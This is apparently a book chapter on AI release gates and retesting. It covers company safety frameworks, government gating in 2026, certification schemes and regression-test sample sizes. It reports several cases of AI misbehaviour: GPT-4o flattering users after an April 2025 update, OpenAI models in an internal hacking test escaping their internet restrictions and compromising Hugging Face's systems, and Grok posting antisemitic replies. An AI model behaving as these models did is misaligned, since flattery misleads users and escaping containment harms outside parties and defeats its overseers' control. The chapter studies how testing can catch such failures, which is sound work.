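The scope of a test determines which faults it can reveal. Whether a fault stops the release depends on a separate rule, called a release gate, which bars release until testers have completed specified tests and someone has judged the results.

### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has six parts. The table shows how the online shop from the previous section might write one for its refund agent.

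| Part | What it settles | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which releases have to pass | Any new version that can issue refunds |
| Required tests | What testers must do first | 1,000 attempts to get a forbidden refund, by persuasion or forgery |
| Threshold | Which result stops the release | A success rate that could plausibly be 1 percent or more |
| Decider | Who judges the result | The head of payments, who has no sales target |
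| Fixes and retests | How a failed version can come back | Every attack that worked, repeated, plus two days of new ones |
| Record | What others can check later | Results, decision and reasons, kept for the insurer |

The shop has to set the threshold before it sees any results. In its earlier test, the measured rate of forbidden refunds was 0.5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly have been 1.3 percent. A manager who decides afterwards which figure to compare with the 1 percent limit can pick the one that allows the launch.

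A flawed version can also pass a retest by luck. Suppose a repair fails and each new round of testing has a 20 percent chance of missing the flaw. A developer that keeps making small changes and retesting, without fixing the flaw, has about a 67 percent chance of getting a clean round within five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). Repeating the attacks that worked before makes this much less likely. The retest also has to cover the version that will launch. UK AISI could not properly do this for GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards.

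If a company can launch a model after a failed test without explaining why, the test is only advice, though it may still change the decision. A test that acts as a gate can allow exceptions, but a named person has to approve each one and record the reason. Most outside testing of AI models is advice. OpenAI describes it as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

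Most of the published evidence comes from the developers themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal.

### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies' safety frameworks all connect test results to release decisions, but they leave different amounts to the judgment of executives.

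| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| What a release needs | Approval based on the company's risk assessments | For a model rated High, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | For a model at a critical capability level, an adequate safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
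| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | "When available and feasible" | "As appropriate" |

The wording in the last row comes from a comparison by Charnock and colleagues, who used Google DeepMind's 2026 framework. None of these phrases requires outside testing before release, so the companies can skip it without breaking their own rules. But the EU's Code of Practice separately requires it in many cases.

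Anthropic's policy used to be much closer to a strict gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that unconditional commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that the old policy gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

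Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument has some merit, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

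Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

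Under the policy, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

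Outside review usually comes after Anthropic's executives have made their decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers.

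Risk Reports appear every three to six months and are not tied to particular releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks. Outsiders can criticise the analysis, but the policy does not set a score that would have stopped the release.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That is a good reason to update tests, but the company could still commit to a threshold for each model before testing it. Thresholds written in words can also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026 because it had "proven difficult to operationalize", according to the company. It published the change and its reasons,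 so outsiders can at least debate whether the new threshold is weaker.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

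This rule has most of the parts of a release gate, but the word "sufficiently" lets the people who apply it decide the threshold. The group that examines the evidence can only make recommendations, and the leaders who make the decision are also responsible for revenue and launch dates.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. Tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model does reach one, a governance body of company employees has to find its safety case adequate before general release. The 2025 version extended these reviews, with the same "adequate" standard, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

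This kind of discretion is common. Every company that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

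On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how the decision to release the update went wrong.

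OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard automated tests before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions, and the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured flattery, though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

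Some expert testers who had tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

Users soon noticed the flattery. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

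The expert testers' judgement was better evidence than the A/B test. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model will do well in a test of whether users like it. The new training reward was also based on users' approval, so the A/B test was likely to share its bias. The expert testers had been asked to judge the model's behaviour and had no such reason to favour the update. Their complaint was vague, but it was the only evidence that pointed to the real fault.

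OpenAI then changed its launch rule, saying it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. Other changes included a trial phase for volunteers and new tests for flattery.

Testers' doubts were previously only advice, but under the new rule they can block a release. The rule doesn't say how much doubt is enough, and a company that stopped every launch over someone's unease would release very little. One solution is to let a doubt trigger a quick, targeted test. Suppose the old model agreed with users' mistaken opinions 10 percent of the time and the new one 25 percent. Asking each model 200 questions would reveal a difference that large about 98 percent of the time. OpenAI could have written and run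 such a test in a day or two, but only after someone guessed that the odd tone was flattery.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

In the GPT-4o case, testers working for OpenAI raised the doubts, and the company later explained what it had done about them. Companies rarely give such accounts for findings by outsiders. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, searched systematically for such accounts. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and counted 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

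Many findings call for no response, since a test may show that a model is safe or may not concern an identifiable company. The researchers therefore kept only adverse, test-based findings that concerned identifiable models or developers and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. This left 211 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

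They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86 percent.

OpenAI's account of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is the kind of response this definition seems meant to include, because the company named CAISI as the finder, described the flaws and said it had fixed them. If OpenAI had fixed the flaws without publishing anything, the study would have had no response to count.

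A company may have good reasons to stay silent. Describing a repair can help attackers find similar weaknesses. The company may have fixed the problem before the outsiders published, or it may have replaced the model they tested with a newer one. It may also have examined the finding and reasonably disagreed. Many repairs before release also follow private reports, which a study of public documents would largely miss.

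The 86 percent therefore measures missing public evidence, and the true share of ignored findings is probably lower. But companies would need to have fixed a very large number of problems without disclosing it for the result to be reassuring. If they had privately dealt with half of the 154, they would still have left 77 of the 179 significant findings, or 43 percent, without a proportionate response.

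Governments responded a little more visibly. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

If developers had to reply to findings, outsiders could tell whether a company had failed to act or had only failed to report what it did. The Belfer study concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Charnock and colleagues, who include the Belfer study's lead author, Stephen Casper, propose a version for embedded assessments. The developer would make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, and report its progress. A company could still reject a finding, but it would have to say so, and readers could judge its reasons. For details that might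 help attackers, a confidential reply to the evaluator would be enough, provided the evaluator could say publicly that the company had fixed the problem.

### Where the gate should stand

Requiring a model to pass tests before public release protects only against harms that begin with that release, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack. It does not prevent a model from causing damage while its developer is still testing it.

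In 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test bypassed restrictions on their internet access and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that at least one of the models had not been released. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and no decision about a public launch could have protected it, because the attack happened during internal testing.

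OpenAI's framework had a rule for models still in development that might have required stronger protection, but only a Critical rating triggered it. The company first gave that rating on 1 September, to GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the incident. The rule had therefore not applied to any model when the incident occurred.

The incident also took place during a test, so the test's result could not have prevented it. A company can't measure a model's hacking ability without letting it try to hack, and until then it doesn't know how strong the containment needs to be. The earliest gate therefore has to be a check of the containment, using a cautious guess about the model based on its predecessors and how training is going. A simple check would be to have a person or an older model try to get out of the test environment before the new model goes in.

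Apollo Research, which objects to testing only the final checkpoint, argues for outside reviews of the training run itself. An outside reviewer could examine sensitive details and publish only a conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs, but it thinks that understanding how a model comes to scheme takes other skills, which a few outside organisations could build up and share among several developers. Apollo acknowledges that this works only if such reviews become normal across the industry. It would also be an obvious candidate to carry them out. UK AISI has also suggested testing a model during training if it exceeds the best earlier models on general benchmarks, which would set a clear and easily checked condition for requiring early tests.

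Companies have begun to assess models before internal use as well as before public release. Astra had to pass an evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it widely, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's controls into three stages. The company contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at scale when it releases them to the public.

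A rating can come late in a model's development, as Astra's did. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI was open about its uncertainty and had nearly four weeks to prepare, but a rule requiring safeguards during development could apply only to the little development that remained.

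Earlier gates use computing power and can delay training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. If all of that fell on one training run with a fixed number of chips, a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

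A model that passes a test midway through training may gain a dangerous ability by the end, so early gates add tests without replacing later ones. More gates also mean more false alarms. If each of four gates independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, about 19 percent of safe models will be stopped at least once. Testers also have limited time, and Anthropic found in 2024 that a three-month testing cycle had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

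Delaying internal use of a new model also delays safety work, because researchers can't study the model or use it to find flaws in others. Outsiders can easily see whether a product has launched, but they have to take a company's word that it held back a model internally. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring its Risk Reports to discuss decisions to deploy certain models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

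These drawbacks are a reason to match the tests at each gate to the harm that becomes possible after it. Containment and monitoring have to be ready before a model gets tools and a network connection. Tests of whether it follows instructions and respects access limits should come before wide use by staff, because their computers hold source code and customer data. The long search for jailbreaks can wait until the gate before public release, because the filters that attackers will face often do not exist until then. Running every test at the first gate would waste testers' time on a system that is about to change.

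A company can also stop before training begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes this as a delay to the model's release and quotes Amodei as saying it could grow if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Both steps may reduce risk, but how long they last depends on whether executives are satisfied, and outsiders have no stated result to check.

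### Government gates in the United States

A company that sets its own conditions for release can also waive them. A government can hold back a release that the company wants, as the US government did in the summer of 2026 under rules it called voluntary.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre. A government team that got the full 30 days would have reasonable time for a focused test, since that is about as long as the 20 business days described as appropriate for most systemic risks in the EU's Code.

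Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

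On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration had pressured the company. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" but considered it the best route to a wider release, which followed in July.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or the date when companies would start using it. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Information found in November that the administration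 was refusing to release information about the framework.

Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. Just Security, a law and policy publication, points out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It adds that the president could not lawfully impose one unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it, and predicts courts would quickly block an attempt.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirm an earlier prediction that the order would create involuntary preapproval in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The agreement between these critics is more notable because they come from different political camps.

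Just Security is right that the order does not create a legal licence, since companies do not have to apply for permission to release a model and commit no offence under the order by releasing one without it. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 19 days will take an informal request seriously. In June, the largest developers in effect needed the government's approval to release a model, although the withdrawal of Fable came after its release and relied on a power meant for exports.

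The government's process fell short of the standards a company should have to meet when deciding a release. The models evidently had some way to return, but the public does not know which result triggered the government's action, which tests the models had to pass, or why they came back. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action arbitrary and after the fact, and suggests that the administration's long-running feud with Anthropic was the real motive. That is hard to prove, but it is also hard for the government to refute without a published threshold or record. RANE says limits on American models could also help Chinese competitors.

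The objection is more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Two days before the withdrawal, Anthropic had published proposals that would let the government block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). A company might prefer a clear public rule even to a lenient secret one, because it can plan its testing around a known threshold and show customers that it passed.

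In September six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on further voluntary measures, including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei now wants legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. A statute could require the government to publish its tests and thresholds, give reasons when it blocks a model, and let the developer appeal to a court. It would also bind companies that never signed the accord. The government would have to keep some technical details secret, because developers could train on a complete list of its hacking tests. It could still publish the level of ability that stops a release without publishing the test questions.

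## When a model must be tested again

A release decision relies on tests of one system at one time, but both the system and the world around it change afterward. Recertification repeats the tests to keep the approval valid, but choosing when to run them is hard. Full tests after every small edit would take up all the testers' time, while with yearly tests a product could run for months on results that no longer describe it.

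### Why results expire

An old test result can stop being true because the system changed, attackers got better, or people started using the system for something else.

Changes to the system are the easiest to notice, at least for the company that makes them. It may replace the weights, edit the system prompt, loosen a filter or connect a new tool. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may miss such changes, because its supplier can change the model without notice.

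Attackers can improve while the system stays the same. UK AISI announced its automated method for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026, so earlier testers of well-defended systems probably had no comparable tool. An unchanged model can also become more capable in practice as outside developers build better scaffolds for it.

Changes in use are easy to miss because the software doesn't have to change. A homework helper tested with adults may end up in primary schools, or a bank may let an agent that used to answer questions start moving money.

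Some test results stay valid longer than others. If testers show that a model can write working attack code, that will always be true of those weights. But if they fail to find a jailbreak, the result may be out of date as soon as somebody publishes a new method. It would make sense for a test report to give each result its own expiry date.

Small risks also add up between tests. Suppose a company edits its prompt every month, and each edit has a 3 percent chance of introducing a serious fault. After twelve edits, the chance of at least one such fault is about 31 percent (1 − 0.97¹²).

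### Four ways to time a retest

Charnock and colleagues compare four timings for reviews inside AI companies, and the comparison works equally well for tests of a model.

Tests at the developer's discretion are the simplest to arrange, so they are useful for trying out a new kind of review. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was one of these, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. But a developer may put off testing until it expects a good result.

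With periodic tests, nobody has to decide whether another one is due. Testers can compare results over time and check whether the company fixed earlier faults. But the next test may come months after an important change, and a company that knows the date can prepare for it.

Event-based tests follow a trigger agreed in advance, such as a big gain in ability, new tools, wider permissions for agents, or the failure of a safeguard. This directs scarce testers to models whose risk has changed. But often only the developer can see that a trigger has occurred, and it has an incentive to call the change minor. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, occur only after harm has been done.

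Unannounced tests can catch companies that improve their practices only for scheduled reviews. A company that runs its monitoring properly only in the three months before each annual review would pass every announced review, but a check on a random day would have a 75 percent chance of catching it. Inspectors already make unannounced visits to nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurant kitchens. Such visits to an AI company are expensive because testers need vetting, supervised devices and staff to answer their questions at short notice. Unannounced tests of the public product cost much less, since anyone with an ordinary account can attack it without telling the company.

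Charnock and colleagues regard all four as stopgaps until companies host permanent evaluators, who would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Until then, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after important events. That combination seems right for model tests too, because testers would come in quickly after an important event, and the regular schedule would limit the damage if a company failed to report one.

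### What counts as a material change

An event-based rule needs to define a material change, meaning one large enough to put earlier results in doubt. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents, proposes a definition in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 comment on draft guidance for financial firms. Under that definition, a change is material if it could reasonably alter the risk of using the system, the effectiveness of a safeguard, the limits within which the firm approved the system, or the conclusion of an earlier assessment.

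Besides new models, its examples include changes to prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring, hosting and the type of customer. They also include events outside the system, such as a new threat, and discoveries about the system, such as a near miss or a previously unknown ability of the model.

The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because a company often can't know whether an edit has weakened a safeguard until it tests the edited system. A manager with a launch date will be tempted to guess that it hasn't. One way to avoid relying on such guesses is to run a small automated test after every change, even a few new lines in a prompt, and use the result to decide whether a bigger test is necessary.

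AIUC generally prefers to retest only what a change affects, provided the firm can show that the rest is unchanged. If a shop doubles the amount its agent can refund, each successful fraud may cost twice as much, but there is little reason to retest whether the agent swears at customers. If the shop switches to a new model, the new weights can alter any behaviour, so it cannot point to any behaviour that the change leaves unaffected.

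### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X from its own account. On 8 July 2025, that account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI attributed the behaviour to an update to code upstream of the bot. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

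xAI looked for the cause by experimenting with the bot's instructions, including removing parts of them to see what changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines it blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* explains, xAI said an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror posts even when they were extremist.

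*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) says Grok's training probably played a role as well. It also reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its main product. But both explanations can be true, since a model with different training might have behaved decently under the same instructions.

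On either explanation, a rule that requires new tests only for new weights would not have applied to the update. Regular tests would have been little better, since a test at a random moment in each quarter has less than a 1 percent chance of falling within a particular 16 hours. A quick test before the update went live might have caught the problem, but only if it gave the bot some hateful posts to answer, because an instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm when the post is polite.

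### AIUC-1, HITRUST and the EU's bank tests

Several schemes already set intervals for retesting. They differ in who attacks the system and in who makes money from the result.

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, getting a certificate takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and to keep it, the company must have the agent technically tested at least every three months. The standard calls for quarterly third-party tests for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, misuse of tools, and any other serious risks on the company's list.

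The company has to document which changes between those tests need formal review, and test those changes before deployment. If its list is incomplete, some changes that need review may be deployed without being tested first.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says AIUC's team also helps companies fix gaps before the tests. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Outside firms such as BSI earn fees for auditing a company's policies and controls. The company picks its own auditor and decides which agent to certify.

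AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and its founders argue that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents failed. This incentive is real but applies only to harms that the insurance covers, and only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. It does less to restrain the auditors, who compete for repeat business as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

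HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has offered a certificate for the security of AI systems since before AIUC-1 existed. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the broader HITRUST assessment that goes with it. Companies must test their AI systems, for example by red-teaming, at least once a year, even if their certificate lasts two. They must also test before deploying a new model and before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure.

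The company is responsible for these tests, and assessors check a sample of its reports. A renewed certificate is evidence that the company has kept testing, but renewal doesn't require an outsider to have attacked the system. HITRUST issues the certificates and accredits the assessors, so both HITRUST and the assessors gain when more companies join.

HITRUST also requires a company to document, test and approve each change to a model before deployment, and to read the supplier's release notes when it upgrades. The requirement mentions new versions and new models but not prompts. A company could comply and still make a prompt edit like xAI's without testing it, unless its general rules for software changes covered prompts.

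The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, and it offers no certificate. Authorities select which of these firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. The tests run on live systems, normally at least every three years, though the authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval. The firm works out which critical functions to include, and the authority must validate the scope.

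Firms can use their own staff as testers with the authority's approval, but must then hire outsiders for at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, can use only outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) counts a mixed team as internal, which closes a loophole. It also requires at least 12 weeks of active attacks. Most of the firm's staff, including its security team, must not know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

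DORA also requires more frequent, less demanding tests. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Clearing houses and securities depositories must check critical systems for vulnerabilities before every deployment or redeployment. This combination is a better model for AI than the three-year interval alone, because it matches small tests to frequent changes and reserves the large test for rare occasions.

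The financial firm pays security companies to do the work. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, estimates that most first tests take around six months and that providers often charge more than £200,000. At the end, the authority confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. This process would be far too slow for AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after the wide release of GPT-5.6, so a six-month test of the older model would have ended long after its successor came out.

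### Recurring duties for frontier developers

The laws and codes for companies that build the most capable models mostly require new documents. Only some require new tests.

| Rule | When the duty arises | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | When something undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, and usually every six months for the company's most capable models | An updated report, plus a new risk assessment with tests if the company deliberately makes a material change |
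| California's SB 53 | With each new or substantially modified model | A report summarising the developer's own risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | After a critical safety incident | A report within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Every year | An independent audit of compliance |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring recertification. Each company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if, for example, further training or new tools materially change what the model can do, people start using it differently, or a serious incident occurs. It must also update the report if there is new evidence that the old tests were unreliable. When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing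 the change.

The Code's six-monthly update has exceptions, including one for models whose abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. An unchanged model can still need new tests, because attackers may have improved in the meantime. The general duty to update should cover that case, but the developer has to recognise when it arises.

SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law lets developers choose which tests to include in their frameworks. New York likewise requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

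Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including the requirement to publish a framework, but doesn't have to test the model by attacking it. A company could therefore pass the audit in a year when nobody outside the company had tested its safeguards.

Some companies have set their own testing intervals. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy from the same year used a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning. These triggers measure further training, so an edit like xAI's would not have brought either company's next test closer. Anthropic's current policy relies on its regular Risk Reports instead.

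### How large a regression test has to be

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything got worse. It suits frequent changes because a computer can run it overnight, but many regression tests are too small to detect the changes that matter.

Suppose the old version fails on 1 percent of prompts and the company wants to know if the new one fails on 2 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (counting apparent improvements as well as declines), and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of prompts for each version is roughly:

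n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With 1 and 2 percent, the formula gives:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The company would then expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. With 300 prompts per version, it would expect 3 and 6 failures, and would detect the doubling less than one time in five.

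The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how rare the failure is and how small a change the company wants to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent takes about 200 prompts per version. A rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 7,700, and one from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 23,500.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, every prompt that failed before fails again and one more in every hundred now fails too, so all the changes go in the same direction. Six changes in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), and about 800 prompts give an 80 percent chance of seeing at least six. In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so some prompts will switch from failure to success by luck, and the company will need more than 800.

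Even a large test can miss a series of small increases in a model's failure rate. Suppose the rate starts at 1 percent and each monthly edit adds a tenth of a percentage point. A test with 2,300 prompts that compares each version with the previous month's would report an increase only slightly more often than if nothing had changed, yet after ten edits the rate would have doubled. The company should therefore keep the answers from the last version it fully tested and approved, and compare each new version with that one.

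### Why a fixed set of tests goes stale

Developers fix the attacks that worked in the last test by training the model on them or adding them to a filter. These fixes are worthwhile, but they make rerunning the old attacks a poor way to predict whether new ones will work.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks and the company has fixed 800 of them one by one. If the model still falls for 10 percent of the attacks the company hasn't dealt with, it will fail on about 20 of the 1,000, or 2 percent. The test makes the model look five times as resistant as it is, because new attacks still succeed 10 percent of the time, as they did before the fixes. Nasr and colleagues found much larger gaps of this kind when they attacked published defences with their own methods.

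Testers have to keep adding new attacks, which makes the results harder to compare. If the old version of a model failed on 1 percent of the attacks in January and the new version fails on 6 percent in July, the model may have become weaker or the attacks stronger. Running July's attacks on the old version can show which. If the old version also fails on 6 percent, the attacks have become stronger. If it still fails on 1 percent, the new version is weaker. Both are problems for the company, but going back to the old version solves only the second. A company that rents its model may not be able to make this comparison, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

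The old attacks are still worth running, since a repair can stop working when the company changes something else. Testers should report results from the old and new attacks separately and keep some prompts secret.

AIUC warns that certification can create "correlated false confidence" if it relies on a few assessors or test methods. If one assessor uses similar attacks on a hundred companies' agents, all of the agents may pass with the same undiscovered fault.

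### A year of retesting

Suppose the online shop's refund agent runs on a model from an outside supplier. The shop edits the agent's prompt on the first of every month, the supplier replaces the model in April and September, and fraudsters get past the agent in July. Before the year begins, the shop agrees on three levels of testing.

| Test | What it involves | Time and cost | What triggers it |
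|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repeat | 2,300 saved requests and every known attack, run automatically | Half a day, $500 | Any change |
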